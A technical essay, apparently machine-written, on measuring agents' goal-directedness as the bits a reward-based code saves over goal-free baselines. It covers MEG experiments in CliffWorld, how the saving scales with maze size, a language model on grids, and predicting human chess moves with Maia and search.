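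The researchers calculated MEG for this reward and for the best position-based utility function they could find using a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. For an optimal policy, MEG was 37.8 nats with the known reward and 34.3 with the network. If the network could represent or closely approximate the known reward, its score should have been at least as high, so the search probably did not find the best function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound in this case.

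They then added noise to the policy at rates from 0.1 to 0.9:

| ε | MEG, known reward (nats) | MEG, fitted utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

MacDermott and colleagues note that both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes less optimal, but they don't discuss how suddenly the first one falls. With 10 per cent noise, MEG for the true reward drops from 37.8 to 2.4 nats, a loss of 94 per cent, although the agent still makes the best move most of the time. MEG depends only on the agent's average reward, so some policy only 2.4 nats away from choosing moves uniformly at random earns as much as this agent.

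The likely cause is the noise model. An ε-greedy agent makes disastrous mistakes as often as harmless ones, and near a cliff the disastrous ones greatly lower its average reward. A soft-optimal policy with the same average reward avoids the disasters but acts much more randomly elsewhere, so it predicts the agent badly. A reward-based code with a constant rate of departures from optimal moves should save roughly 20 to 26 nats on the same behaviour, depending on how many moves are tied. The choice of noise model would then change the result by a factor of about ten, with the same agent, reward and baseline.

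The fitted utility scores 26.1 nats on this agent, eleven times as much as the reward the agent was built to pursue. A flexible utility function can apparently compensate for the wrong noise model by changing the values of the cells until soft-optimal play reproduces the agent's mistakes. Someone who used MEG to choose between the two would pick the fitted function over the true reward.

The last value for the known reward is also odd, because it rises from 0.001 to 0.008 as the noise increases from 0.8 to 0.9. The rise would make sense if ε is the rate of departures from the best move, as in Orseau and colleagues' work. With four moves, uniform guessing would then correspond to ε = 0.75, and an agent with ε = 0.9 would choose the best move less often than chance. MEG counts reliable failure as goal-directed, so the score would rise again.

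The fitted scores support this reading. If a noisy agent keeps the share of the 34.3 nats that its randomness allows, it should score 11.0 at ε = 0.3 and 1.3 at ε = 0.6. The reported values are 11.0 and 1.0. At ε = 0.9, the same calculation gives 1.8, but the network reached only 0.09. A utility that depends on position can't easily express "any move except the best one", and the search may also have missed a utility that scores higher.

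In the second experiment, the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal to more cells along the top row and last column, and calculated an optimal policy for each version.

| Cells in the goal | MEG, known reward (nats) | MEG, fitted utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues argue that the score for the known reward declines because more policies do well, which makes doing well weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The small rise from three cells to four doesn't fit this explanation. The fitted score stays high because the optimal policy always goes to the nearest goal cells. A utility function that rewards only those cells predicts the agent better than the actual reward, which also covers cells the agent hardly visits.

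With four goal cells, the fitted utility is ahead by 16.5 nats per run, not counting the nats needed to describe the function. If the function is simply "reach this cell", naming one of 40 cells takes 3.7 nats, less than the lead from a single run. Giving every cell its own value with 8 bits of precision takes 222 nats, which the lead exceeds after 14 runs. A network with 256 hidden units has many more parameters, so its description would be longer unless someone finds a shorter way to describe what it computes.

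### Objections to MEG

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise MEG for failing to distinguish an agent's goal from its capacity to reach it. They imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, so its optimal and random behaviour look the same. They also imagine a mouse that collects black holes, in a grid where it ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes.

For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues have a theorem that MEG is zero for any utility the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour would be equally goal-directed. They add that the theorem may not cover the black hole, depending on what it means for the mouse to affect the outcome.

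The second reply seems weak, because the proof requires only that every policy have the same average utility, and this is true of the black hole under any description. The first reply identifies a real ambiguity, because a score of zero can mean that the agent has no interest in the goal or that it had no opportunity to show any. MacDermott and colleagues accept this. They describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

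MacDermott and colleagues list a limitation that affects any measure based on what an agent happens to do. Two policies that differ only in their move in the first state can have scores that differ by any amount if that move sends the agents to different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest that changing the environment and measuring again might separate a real goal from one that merely coincided with it in the original runs, but they leave this to future work.

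One way to separate goals from abilities is to measure the abilities first. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a language model's abilities from simpler tasks, then compares its behaviour in a larger task with the best those abilities would allow. This distinguishes a model that fails because it can't measure accurately from one that doesn't use the abilities it has. Rajcic and Søgaard think this method could in principle deal with the cases of the stone and the black hole.

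The same work also tried a more direct measure, the number of times a model repeats a measurement to improve its estimate of a height. Each extra measurement helps less than the one before, so persistence might indicate a goal. However, language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, and the count can't distinguish this from deliberate effort. A context model could help because it would predict a stuck model's repeats almost perfectly, so the candidate reward would add almost no compression.

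### Policies drawn from random rewards

Xu and Rivera compare ways of drawing a whole policy, rather than codes for single moves. The simplest way is to choose an action for each state at random. Another is to draw a random reward for every transition and use a policy that is optimal for those rewards. A variant assigns rewards to only some transitions, as a stand-in for simple goals. They measure a policy's goal-directedness by dividing its probability under a reward-based draw by its probability under a less goal-directed draw. The logarithm of this ratio is again a saving in bits.

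In Xu and Rivera's main test, each environment had 10 states and 4 actions. Such an environment has about a million deterministic policies, so a uniform code takes 20 bits and no reward can save more than that. Checking every possible reward would take too long, so they trained a classifier to distinguish policies that came from a reward from those that did not. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, and both kinds were equally common in training, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). At p = 0.99, the ratio is 99, which corresponds to a saving of log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits.

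They generated 10,000 environments in which every state had an action that left the agent where it was. Optimal policies stayed in place less often than random ones, and this was the most useful feature for the classifier. The next most useful was the number of other states the agent could reach directly from the states on its path. A neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. This suggests that a goal-free rule such as "rarely stay put" would provide a good part of the compression that the rewards provide over uniform guessing.

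In environments without such structure, the rewards did not seem to compress the agent's actions. When Xu and Rivera made each action lead to every state with random probabilities and drew 10,000 rewards, the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times. Drawing 10,000 policies at random from a million would give about the same result. A policy that is optimal for an arbitrary reward is then as hard to describe as any other, so compression depends on the structure of the environment as well as on the agent.

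Xu and Rivera call random policies a very poor baseline for highly coherent ones, because telling the two apart is too easy. They propose comparing random policies with policies for random rewards, and then comparing those with policies for sparse rewards. The ratios from the two comparisons multiply, so the savings in bits add up, and each comparison shows what one further assumption contributes. But in their small environments, the classifiers couldn't reliably make the second distinction, between sparse rewards and rewards on every transition.

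Tests in Taxi, a simulated game with 500 states in which the agent picks up and delivers passengers, were inconclusive. Classifiers could sort policies like those they had trained on, but gave surprising results on others. When the researchers randomly replaced actions that kept a trained policy in place, the ratings went up. In another test, they switched 70 to 80 actions so that the policy got stuck in loops. This should have lowered its rating, but they report that the test failed. The classifiers may have learned to recognise movement instead of the pursuit of a goal.

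### Language models on grids

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports this kind of experiment on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received each grid as text and chose one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open rooms to mazes, with ten runs on each. The researchers measured how often the model made an optimal move and how far its choices differed from an optimal policy's, but they didn't compare the goal with a goal-free model of its moves.

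One of their tests does bear on goal-free explanations. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant difference in any of their measures. A habit such as preferring to go right should have made some of these versions easier than others, while a planner with the right goal does equally well on all of them. The result therefore favours the goal over simple directional habits as an explanation, but it doesn't measure the difference in bits.

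They also placed a useless key in some grids. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Treating the key as a second goal would hardly shorten the code, because the model made optimal moves 97.2 per cent of the time, which leaves about three departures in 100 moves. If one of the three wrong moves in each cell leads towards the key, knowing about the attraction saves about half a bit per departure, or 1.5 bits in 100 moves. Stating the second goal could easily take more bits than that. Even a preference that is clear in the percentages can therefore need a long record of moves before it gives a positive compression gain.

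No published study seems to run several goal-free baselines on the same trained agents. Orseau and colleagues compared a learning baseline with a reward but steered the triangle by hand. MacDermott and colleagues used computed policies and only the uniform baseline. The CliffWorld policies would suit such a study well because their true reward and noise rate are known, and adding a context model, a table of actions by cell and a cloned network would take little work.

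## How the saving changes with the size of the environment

A reward for reaching the exit takes the same short description in a maze of any size, while a table of moves grows with the maze, so the compression gain should rise with the size of the environment. This applies only to simple rewards, because a reward that gives every cell its own arbitrary value grows as fast as the table. Whether the gain rises also depends on how often the agent visits each situation and on what the goal-free model can observe.

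### Larger mazes

Suppose each of a maze's n cells has exactly one optimal move, the agent always takes it, and the record contains ten moves from each cell. The baseline is the state table that learns separate probabilities for each cell. Under its count formula, T identical moves in one cell take log₂[(T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3)/6] bits, or 8.16 bits for ten moves. The reward-based code uses log₂ n bits to specify the exit and log₂(10n + 1) bits to record that all the moves were optimal.

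| Cells | Moves | State table (bits) | Reward-based code (bits) | Gain (bits) | Gain per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160 | 130.6 | 11.3 | 119.2 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 640 | 522.2 | 15.3 | 506.9 | 0.79 |
| 256 | 2,560 | 2,088.9 | 19.3 | 2,069.6 | 0.81 |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | 8,355.7 | 23.3 | 8,332.4 | 0.81 |

(These figures treat the exit as a cell like any other, although the agent would not move there. Leaving it out lowers each gain by about 8 bits.)

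Each time the maze quadruples in size, the state table takes four times as many bits and the reward-based code takes four bits more, two to name the exit and two to count the optimal moves. The total gain is therefore 70 times as large in the largest maze as in the smallest. The gain per move rises by only 9 per cent, because it depends mainly on how many moves the table has seen in each cell:

| Moves recorded in each cell | State table, bits per move |
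|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

In a large maze the reward-based code adds almost no bits per move, so these figures are close to the gain per move. Suppose the observer of the 1,024-cell maze has only 160 moves, all from one run. A shortest route never visits a cell twice, so the table never has an earlier move from the same cell to predict from, and it takes the full 320 bits. The reward-based code takes 17.3 bits, a gain of 1.89 bits per move, compared with 0.75 for the same number of moves in the 16-cell maze. The agent plays perfectly in both mazes, but the table has far fewer examples per cell in the large one.

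Research on imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert, describes the same shortage. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) defines behavioural cloning for a finite set of states as copying how often the expert took each action in visited states and choosing uniformly at random in all others. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that if the expert always acts the same way in a given state, the program's errors all come from states missing from the recorded runs. With |S| states and N recorded runs, the expected error rate is at most of the order of |S|/N, so the number of runs must grow in proportion to the number of states to keep this bound constant.

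The corresponding bound on the clone's lost reward is on the order of |S|H²/N for runs of H steps, capped at H. The extra factors of H arise because one wrong move may lead the clone to more states that its training data doesn't cover. A clone used as the baseline for a code avoids this problem because it predicts each action from the state the real agent reached. A clone can therefore compress a robot's recorded actions quite well even if it is useless for controlling the robot.

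The table also grows with the number of possible goals. If any of 20 lamps in the 1,024-cell maze may be lit, and the agent always goes to the lit one, the table needs 20,480 entries, while the instruction "go to the lit lamp" stays the same. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, prove a similar result for learners that face |C| tasks in one environment. For any imitation learner, the average loss in some cases is of order H|S||C|/K after K demonstrations, up to a maximum of H. A planner's loss doesn't depend on the number of tasks, because every observed transition helps it with all of them, while an expert's action shows only what to do in one task.

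Their planner has to learn the environment by exploring, so it has the advantage only when there are very many tasks. It must also be able to evaluate success in a new task. If it has to estimate each task's reward separately, it incurs the same penalty as the imitator. In the maze with the lamps, this would mean stating a new reward for each lamp instead of one reward that covers them all.

### The map inside the table

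If the baseline is instead a table of preferred moves with a single error rate for the whole maze, the gain is 2n − log₂ n bits, where n is the number of cells. That is 28 bits for 16 cells and 2,038 bits for 1,024 cells. The gain doesn't grow as more moves are recorded, so in the larger maze it averages 0.2 bits per move after ten visits to each cell and 0.002 after a thousand.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, help explain what these 2n bits contain. They consider an observer who treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely in an environment with n states and m actions. They prove that learning which deterministic policy is optimal for some reward gives this observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The result holds for every reward that depends only on the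 state and isn't the same in all states.

The proof relies on a symmetry between policies. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ turns each environment in which one policy is optimal into an environment in which the other is. With m actions and n states, each of the m^n possible policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the environments, and learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of m^n. With four actions and 1,024 states, this information amounts to 2,048 bits, the size of the table of preferred moves. Someone who doesn't know the environment can't, on average, describe the optimal policy in fewer bits, even if they know the goal.

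For example, in a maze without loops, the best move in each cell points along the only route to the exit, so drawing every best move as an arrow traces every passage. The table of best moves is therefore a map with the exit marked. If the reader has neither the map nor the exit, the best code for the two together takes exactly as many bits as the best code for the table, so the goal saves nothing. The goal's advantage in a large maze thus comes from information that both sides already have and that the table can't use. The goal still helps someone who needs the map anyway or uses it for several exits.

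Harwood and colleagues' theorem covers only optimal policies that are deterministic and have no memory. It also requires that relabelling the actions in any state leave the observer's prior unchanged. Ordinary grids don't satisfy this condition, since "up" leads upwards in every cell. Such regularities can make a goal-free rule short however large the environment is.

### An open room

Suppose a room has no inner walls and its exit is in the top left corner, and the agent goes left until it reaches the exit's column and then goes up. The rule "If the exit is to the left, go left; otherwise go up" describes this behaviour in a room of any size, without a planner. A context model can learn the rule if its context is the direction of the exit, which has only three possible values here (left and up, straight left, or straight up).

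In most cells, both left and up lie on a shortest route, so the reward-based code needs an extra bit to record which one the agent chose. The code lengths below are for this agent and for another without that habit, which makes each of the two optimal moves five times out of ten. The record contains ten moves from every cell except the exit.

| Code | Left first, 16 cells | Left first, 1,024 cells | No habit, 16 cells | No habit, 1,024 cells |
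|---|---|---|---|---|
| State table | 122 | 8,348 | 194 | 16,014 |
| Reward-based code | 101 | 9,633 | 101 | 9,633 |
| Direction of the exit as context | 46 | 92 | 132 | 9,695 |

For the agent that goes left first, the gain over the state table falls from 21 bits in the small room to −1,286 bits in the large one. The agent always takes a shortest route, but the larger room gives it more opportunities to show a habit that the reward doesn't predict. An observer can fix this by giving the planner a fixed order of preference for breaking ties. Specifying one of the 24 possible orders takes 4.6 bits, and the reward-based code for the large room drops to 28 bits.

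With this repair, the reward has a similar advantage over the direction rule for both agents, about 30 bits in the small room and slightly over 60 in the large one. The large room has 64 times as many cells, but the advantage only about doubles. Most of the advantage comes from the bits the context model needs to learn three sets of probabilities.

Calling the direction rule goal-free is questionable, because computing the direction of the exit requires knowing which cell is the exit. The figures for the direction rule therefore include the 4 or 10 bits needed to name that cell, as do those for the reward-based code. If the model were given the directions of 20 objects and had to pick one, its choice would amount to a candidate reward. It would lack only a planner, which an open room doesn't require. If a U-shaped wall stood between the agent and the exit, a planner would go round it, but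 an agent that followed the direction of the exit would walk into the pocket and stay there.

The agent can also sense the direction. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that doesn't know its own position or the cheese's but can smell, at every step, which way the cheese is. The baseline should then include the direction too. A table with two entries, one for each smell, predicts the mouse's actions as well as the goal does in a corridor of any length. It seems reasonable to count a feature as part of the goal if the observer has to compute it from the candidate goal, and as part of the baseline if the agent receives it as an observation.

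The room also shows why the condition about relabelling matters. Suppose someone shuffled the agent's four controls separately in each cell, so that the same button led up in one cell and left in the next. Knowing the exit's direction would no longer help predict which button the agent presses. Each cell would need its own entry again, so the gain would grow with the size of the room.

### Short rewards with complicated policies

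The saving from a goal can keep growing with the environment only if no short rule reproduces the optimal policy. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied when no such rule exists by comparing the size of the smallest circuit or neural network that can represent an environment and its reward with the size needed to represent the optimal policy.

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gives an example in which the state is a single number s between 0 and 1, written in binary, such as 0.10110. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part, which shifts all the digits one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit after the point is 1, and a small penalty whenever it uses action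 1.

With H = 4, an agent at 0.10110 moves to 0.0110 if it takes action 0 and to 0.0111 if it takes action 1. The 1 that action 1 puts in the fourth place moves left at each later step and eventually earns a reward that outweighs the penalty for taking action 1. If the fifth digit had been 1, the shift alone would have put a 1 there. The optimal policy is therefore to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0.

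That digit alternates between its two values along the line from 0 to 1, so the policy divides the line into 2^(H+1) intervals, or about 2.1 million for H = 20. The graph of each action's effect, by contrast, has at most three straight pieces for any H. Dong and colleagues prove that a policy made of straight pieces needs a number of them that grows exponentially with H to earn even 92 per cent of the optimal reward. A neural network with a fixed number of layers would need exponentially many units.

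A table with one entry per interval would therefore take about 2.1 million bits, and a short reward would have a very large gain over it. But a model that can read binary digits needs only two entries, one for each value of digit H + 1. Adding this one feature removes nearly all of the gain, as adding the direction of the exit did, because the policy is complicated only for models that lack it.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) gives a case that no such feature can simplify unless the feature does the hard computation itself. Each state contains a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables. The agent can give up immediately for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one by one and receive 1 if the formula is true. Checking a finished answer is easy, but to choose the right first move, the agent has to know whether any setting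 of the variables makes the formula true. This is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, so no fast rule gets every formula right unless P = NP.

The gain over a baseline with limited time can keep growing with the number of variables n, though an ideal compressor could still try all 2^n answers. If a formula with 50 variables has a single solution, the goal predicts all 51 choices, while a model that can't find the solution may need up to 51 bits to encode them. The next formula is different, so a model can't build a table from the agent's earlier actions as it can in a maze.

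Feng and Zhong also describe the opposite case. An agent evaluates the gates of a logic circuit one at a time and receives a reward if the final output is 1. It is hard to compute in advance whether the agent will get the reward, but a simple policy, such as evaluating any gate whose inputs are known, is optimal. The reward has no lasting advantage over that rule, however large the circuit. Dong and colleagues note that an environment can also contain detail that doesn't affect the reward. Adding such detail lengthens the map but not the policy.

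The 3-SAT result leaves open whether someone could do the hard computation once for a particular environment and then store a compact policy. Allender, Arora and colleagues rule this out in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* for one family of environments with short descriptions and very simple rewards. Under the standard complexity-theory assumption that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, no polynomial-size circuit can represent a policy that earns even a small fraction of the optimal reward in all of these environments.

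*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) reached a similar conclusion for optimal policies by a different method. It adds that a policy may be hard to find and still be very short, just as it can be hard to determine whether a program halts even though the answer is a single bit. A policy can also have a short description when its full table is long. Ten coins have 1,024 possible arrangements, so a full table has 1,024 entries, but "always do the same thing" is short for any number of coins.

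Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found an exponential gap between the complexity of environments and that of their optimal action values, but only for circuits of constant depth. Feng and Zhong point out that ordinary neural networks can represent those values, so the gap would not limit a neural clone. All of these theorems are about specially constructed environments, so they show that a short goal's advantage can grow very fast, but not how often it does. The only evidence of how often this happens comes from Dong and colleagues, who generated random environments with simple dynamics and found that a fair proportion had action values much more complicated than their dynamics.

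### A language model on grids of different sizes

The calculations for mazes assumed that the agent plays equally well at every size, but real agents often don't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that GPT-OSS-20B's share of optimal moves fell as the grids got larger. The last column converts this share into bits saved over uniform guessing, assuming that one of the four moves is optimal in each cell and that mistakes are spread equally over the other three.

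| Grid | Optimal moves | Bits saved per move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 1.78 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 1.65 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 1.12 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 0.94 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 0.92 |

The saving falls faster than the accuracy. An agent that makes 95 per cent of its moves optimally saves 1.63 bits per move, and one at 75 per cent saves 0.79, less than half as much. Mistakes take many bits to record, and they also make the correct moves less predictable. Longer routes could offset this in the total saving per run. If accuracy fell from 95 per cent on the smallest grids to 75 per cent on the largest, but routes grew from 10 moves to 20, each run would save about 16 bits in both cases.

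Accuracy also fell as walls became denser, from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in mazes without loops. The conversion applies directly to these mazes, because each cell has only one optimal move, and gives 0.55 bits per move. In an open grid two moves are usually optimal, in which case perfect play saves only 1 bit per move, not 2. The difference in bits between open grids and mazes is therefore smaller than it would be if the conversion applied directly to both.

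Uniform guessing is an especially weak baseline in a maze, because walls block two of the four moves in a corridor. If the model reliably avoids walls, a rule that only excludes blocked moves saves 1 bit per move there, more than the 0.55 bits the goal saves on average. Compared with that rule, the reward-based code, which has a single error rate, might have a negative gain, even though the model reaches the exit in many runs and the goal may well help predict its choices at forks.

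Some of the mistakes may come from a faulty internal map rather than a weaker pursuit of the goal. The researchers trained small networks to reconstruct, from the model's internal activations, where it represented the walls, itself and the goal. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. However, only 82.5 per cent of all moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, compared with 86.9 per cent on the real one. By the same conversion, giving the planner the reconstructed map would save 1.05 bits per move, compared with 1.23 for the real map.

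The researchers suggest that the reconstruction loses information by reducing a blurred position to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, more moves counted as optimal than on the real grid. However, each additional candidate lets more moves count as optimal, which would raise a random agent's score too. A code length would include the bits needed to choose among the candidates, so it could show whether the blurred map predicts better.

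### Totals, bits per action and fractions

The total gain shows whether a goal is worth stating for one particular record, but it is misleading for comparing agents in environments of different sizes. The perfect agent gained 119 bits in the small maze and 8,332 in the large one, though it played no better in the large one. MEG's upper limit also grows with the number of decisions, and MacDermott and colleagues note that a larger problem gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

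Bits per action can be compared between records of different lengths, provided that a learning baseline has had about the same number of examples of each situation in each record. Otherwise the comparison measures the baseline's lack of data, as it did when the same perfect agent scored 0.75 in one maze and 1.89 in the other. A baseline that doesn't learn, such as uniform guessing, avoids this problem, but the gain then includes savings that a model of simple habits could achieve without a goal.

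Dividing the gain by the baseline's code length helps when the number of available actions differs. A saving of 1 bit per move is the maximum possible with two actions but only half the maximum with four. The fraction is less useful when the baseline is very long. In the two mazes with ten visits to each cell, the reward removes 91 and 99.7 per cent of the state table's bits, although the gain per move is almost the same. No code can predict random choices between tied moves, so these choices also limit the fraction, and a perfect agent scores lower in an open room than in a maze.

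Readers can work out the other figures if an observer reports the total gain, the number of actions, the number of distinct situations and the number of visits to each. Plotting the total gain against the length of the record is even more informative. In the 1,024-cell maze, the gain over a table of preferred moves stops rising at 2,038 bits, once the agent has visited every cell. If the curve is still rising long after the baseline has seen every situation many times, the goal predicts something the baseline can't learn from more examples.

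## Predicting human moves in board games by imitation and by search

Chess is a much larger environment than any of these grids, and online sites have recorded billions of human moves in it. The reward is winning, and both the player and the observer can know the whole environment from the rules. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) points out that chess also has the advantages that computers play better than any human, so a weak planner need not limit the prediction, and that ratings measure how well each person plays. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 per cent of the time.

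Board games can show how many bits a known goal saves compared with a strong goal-free model, in this case a neural network trained on millions of games to imitate people. They don't test whether a goal exists, since hardly anyone doubts that chess players want to win. Researchers test these networks on games outside the training data, so the code lengths don't include the bits needed to encode what the networks learned.

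### Playing to win and playing like a person

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared two chess engines that play to win, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, with Maia, which learns to predict human moves. Stockfish searches possible continuations and, in the version they used, scored the resulting positions using rules written by experts. Leela combines search with a neural network that learned from games against itself. Maia uses a similar network without search and has nine versions, each for players at one rating level, from 1100 to 1900.

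Stockfish chose the human's move in 33 to 41 per cent of positions, Leela in up to 46 per cent and Maia in up to 52.9 per cent. The tests left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine versions with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. They report these move-matching rates, in per cent:

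| Model | Rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Leela, best version | 40.5 | 44.5 | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

An observer can turn an engine's best move into a reward-based code by adding a noise parameter. Suppose a position has 32 legal moves and a player rated 1900 makes Stockfish's move 41 per cent of the time, with the other 31 moves equally likely. Encoding the player's move then takes about 3.9 bits, compared with 5 for uniform guessing and about 2.1 for Maia 1900, an imitation model. The engine-based code saves 1.1 bits per move over uniform guessing but uses 1.8 more than Maia. A soft-optimal model based on Stockfish's scores should do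 better, since people who miss the best move often find a good one, but it would need a large improvement to match Maia.

N-gram models are a simpler baseline. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) trained them for seven skill groups and found that their predictions became less certain as games approached the middle game, probably because openings repeat from game to game while later sequences are mostly new.

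### How far ahead the planner should look

Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searches makes it play worse, but doesn't make it play like a weak human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every limited version predicted the moves of players rated 1900 better than those of players rated 1100. Even for weak players, the strongest versions were generally the best predictors.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compared people's moves in unfamiliar games with those of a shallow planner, an expert planner and random play. Unlike in chess, the shallow planner was generally the most accurate. The paper also reports the average log probability of the moves under each model. Subtracting the figure for random play gives the gain per move over uniform guessing, before counting any parameters. Chess players may differ because experience has taught them to recognise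 good moves that a shallow search would miss. Beginners at a new game have little to rely on except a brief search.

Four-in-a-row is small enough to study such planning in detail. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of 4 by 9 cells, so uniform guessing takes 5.2 bits for the first move and less for each later one. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) had 27 language models play 1,404 games against each other and used their written reasoning to reconstruct which continuations they considered. It concludes that their planning is short-sighted. A reward-based code with a deep planner might therefore compress their moves poorly even if every model was trying to win.

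### Accuracy and code length

The move-matching rate measures only how often the human played the model's first choice. Suppose two models always rank the same move first out of five, and people play that move 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. One model gives the first choice a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, and both split the rest evenly. Their accuracy is identical, but encoding the moves takes an average of 1.77 bits per move with the first model and 2.22 with the second, because the second gives each of the other four moves a probability of only 0.025.

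*UniMaia* (2026) also reports expected accuracy, the average probability that a model gives the human's move. This isn't code length either. A model that gives two successive moves probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has the same expected accuracy as one that gives both 0.5, but it needs 6.7 bits to encode the pair instead of 2.

The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the code length in bits per move. Tang and colleagues report average perplexities of 5.26 for Maia 1500, 4.67 for Maia 1900 and 4.07 for Maia-2, which correspond to 2.40, 2.22 and 2.03 bits per move. (Their introduction calls the 4.67 and 4.07 bits, which must be a slip.) Maia 1500 and Maia 1900 have almost the same average accuracy, but their code lengths differ by 0.17 bits per move, or about 7 bits over 40 moves. This comparison is not exact, because the accuracies and perplexities come from different sets of positions.

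### Search that stays close to human play

In the first attempt to add search to Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it explore ten continuations before each prediction, and its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that search raised accuracy when its settings kept it closer to the imitation network.

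Let τ(a) be the probability that the imitation network gives to move a, and let Q(a) be the value that the search finds for it, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The new policy π maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π‖τ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from τ. The number λ sets how much expected reward the policy gives up to stay close to human play. The solution is

π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ τ(a′) exp(Q(a′)/λ).

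The search reweights the imitation network's probabilities. When λ is very large, the policy is pure imitation, and as λ approaches zero, it always plays the highest-value move. If τ is uniform, π is the soft-optimal policy with β = 1/λ.

Jacob and colleagues used this form for the board game Diplomacy. For chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, the method in Leela, which explores promising continuations more often. This search approximately solves the same problem with the divergence reversed to D(τ‖π), which gives π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The paper prints a plus sign before this divergence, but a minus is needed to keep the policy close to τ.) A setting c controls the strength of the pull toward τ. They ran 50 simulations per move, which made λ equal to c/7.

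Suppose the imitation network gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each, and the search values one of them 0.1 higher, or five percentage points in the chance of winning. With c = 2, the better move's probability rises to 0.585. This shortens the description of the person's move by 0.23 bits if they play the better move and lengthens it by 0.27 bits otherwise, so the search helps only if people play the better move more than 54 per cent of the time. With c = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.76, and people would have to play the better move more than 64 per cent of the time for the search to help.

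The table gives the results for Maia 1900 on players at its own level, and for a Go network on professional games. The code lengths are converted from the reported cross-entropies, which are presumably in nats. The last two columns show how often the program with search beat the network without it, counting draws as half a win.

| Setting | Chess: accuracy | Chess: bits per move | Go: accuracy | Go: bits per move | Chess: wins | Go: wins |
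|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 2.077 | 57.8% | 2.002 | – | – |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 2.062 | 58.1% | 1.965 | 72% | 73% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 2.052 | 58.3% | 1.961 | 80% | 81% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 2.046 | 58.5% | 1.965 | 88% | 88% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 2.082 | 58.1% | 2.007 | 92% | 95% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 2.206 | 57.1% | 2.132 | 94% | 96% |

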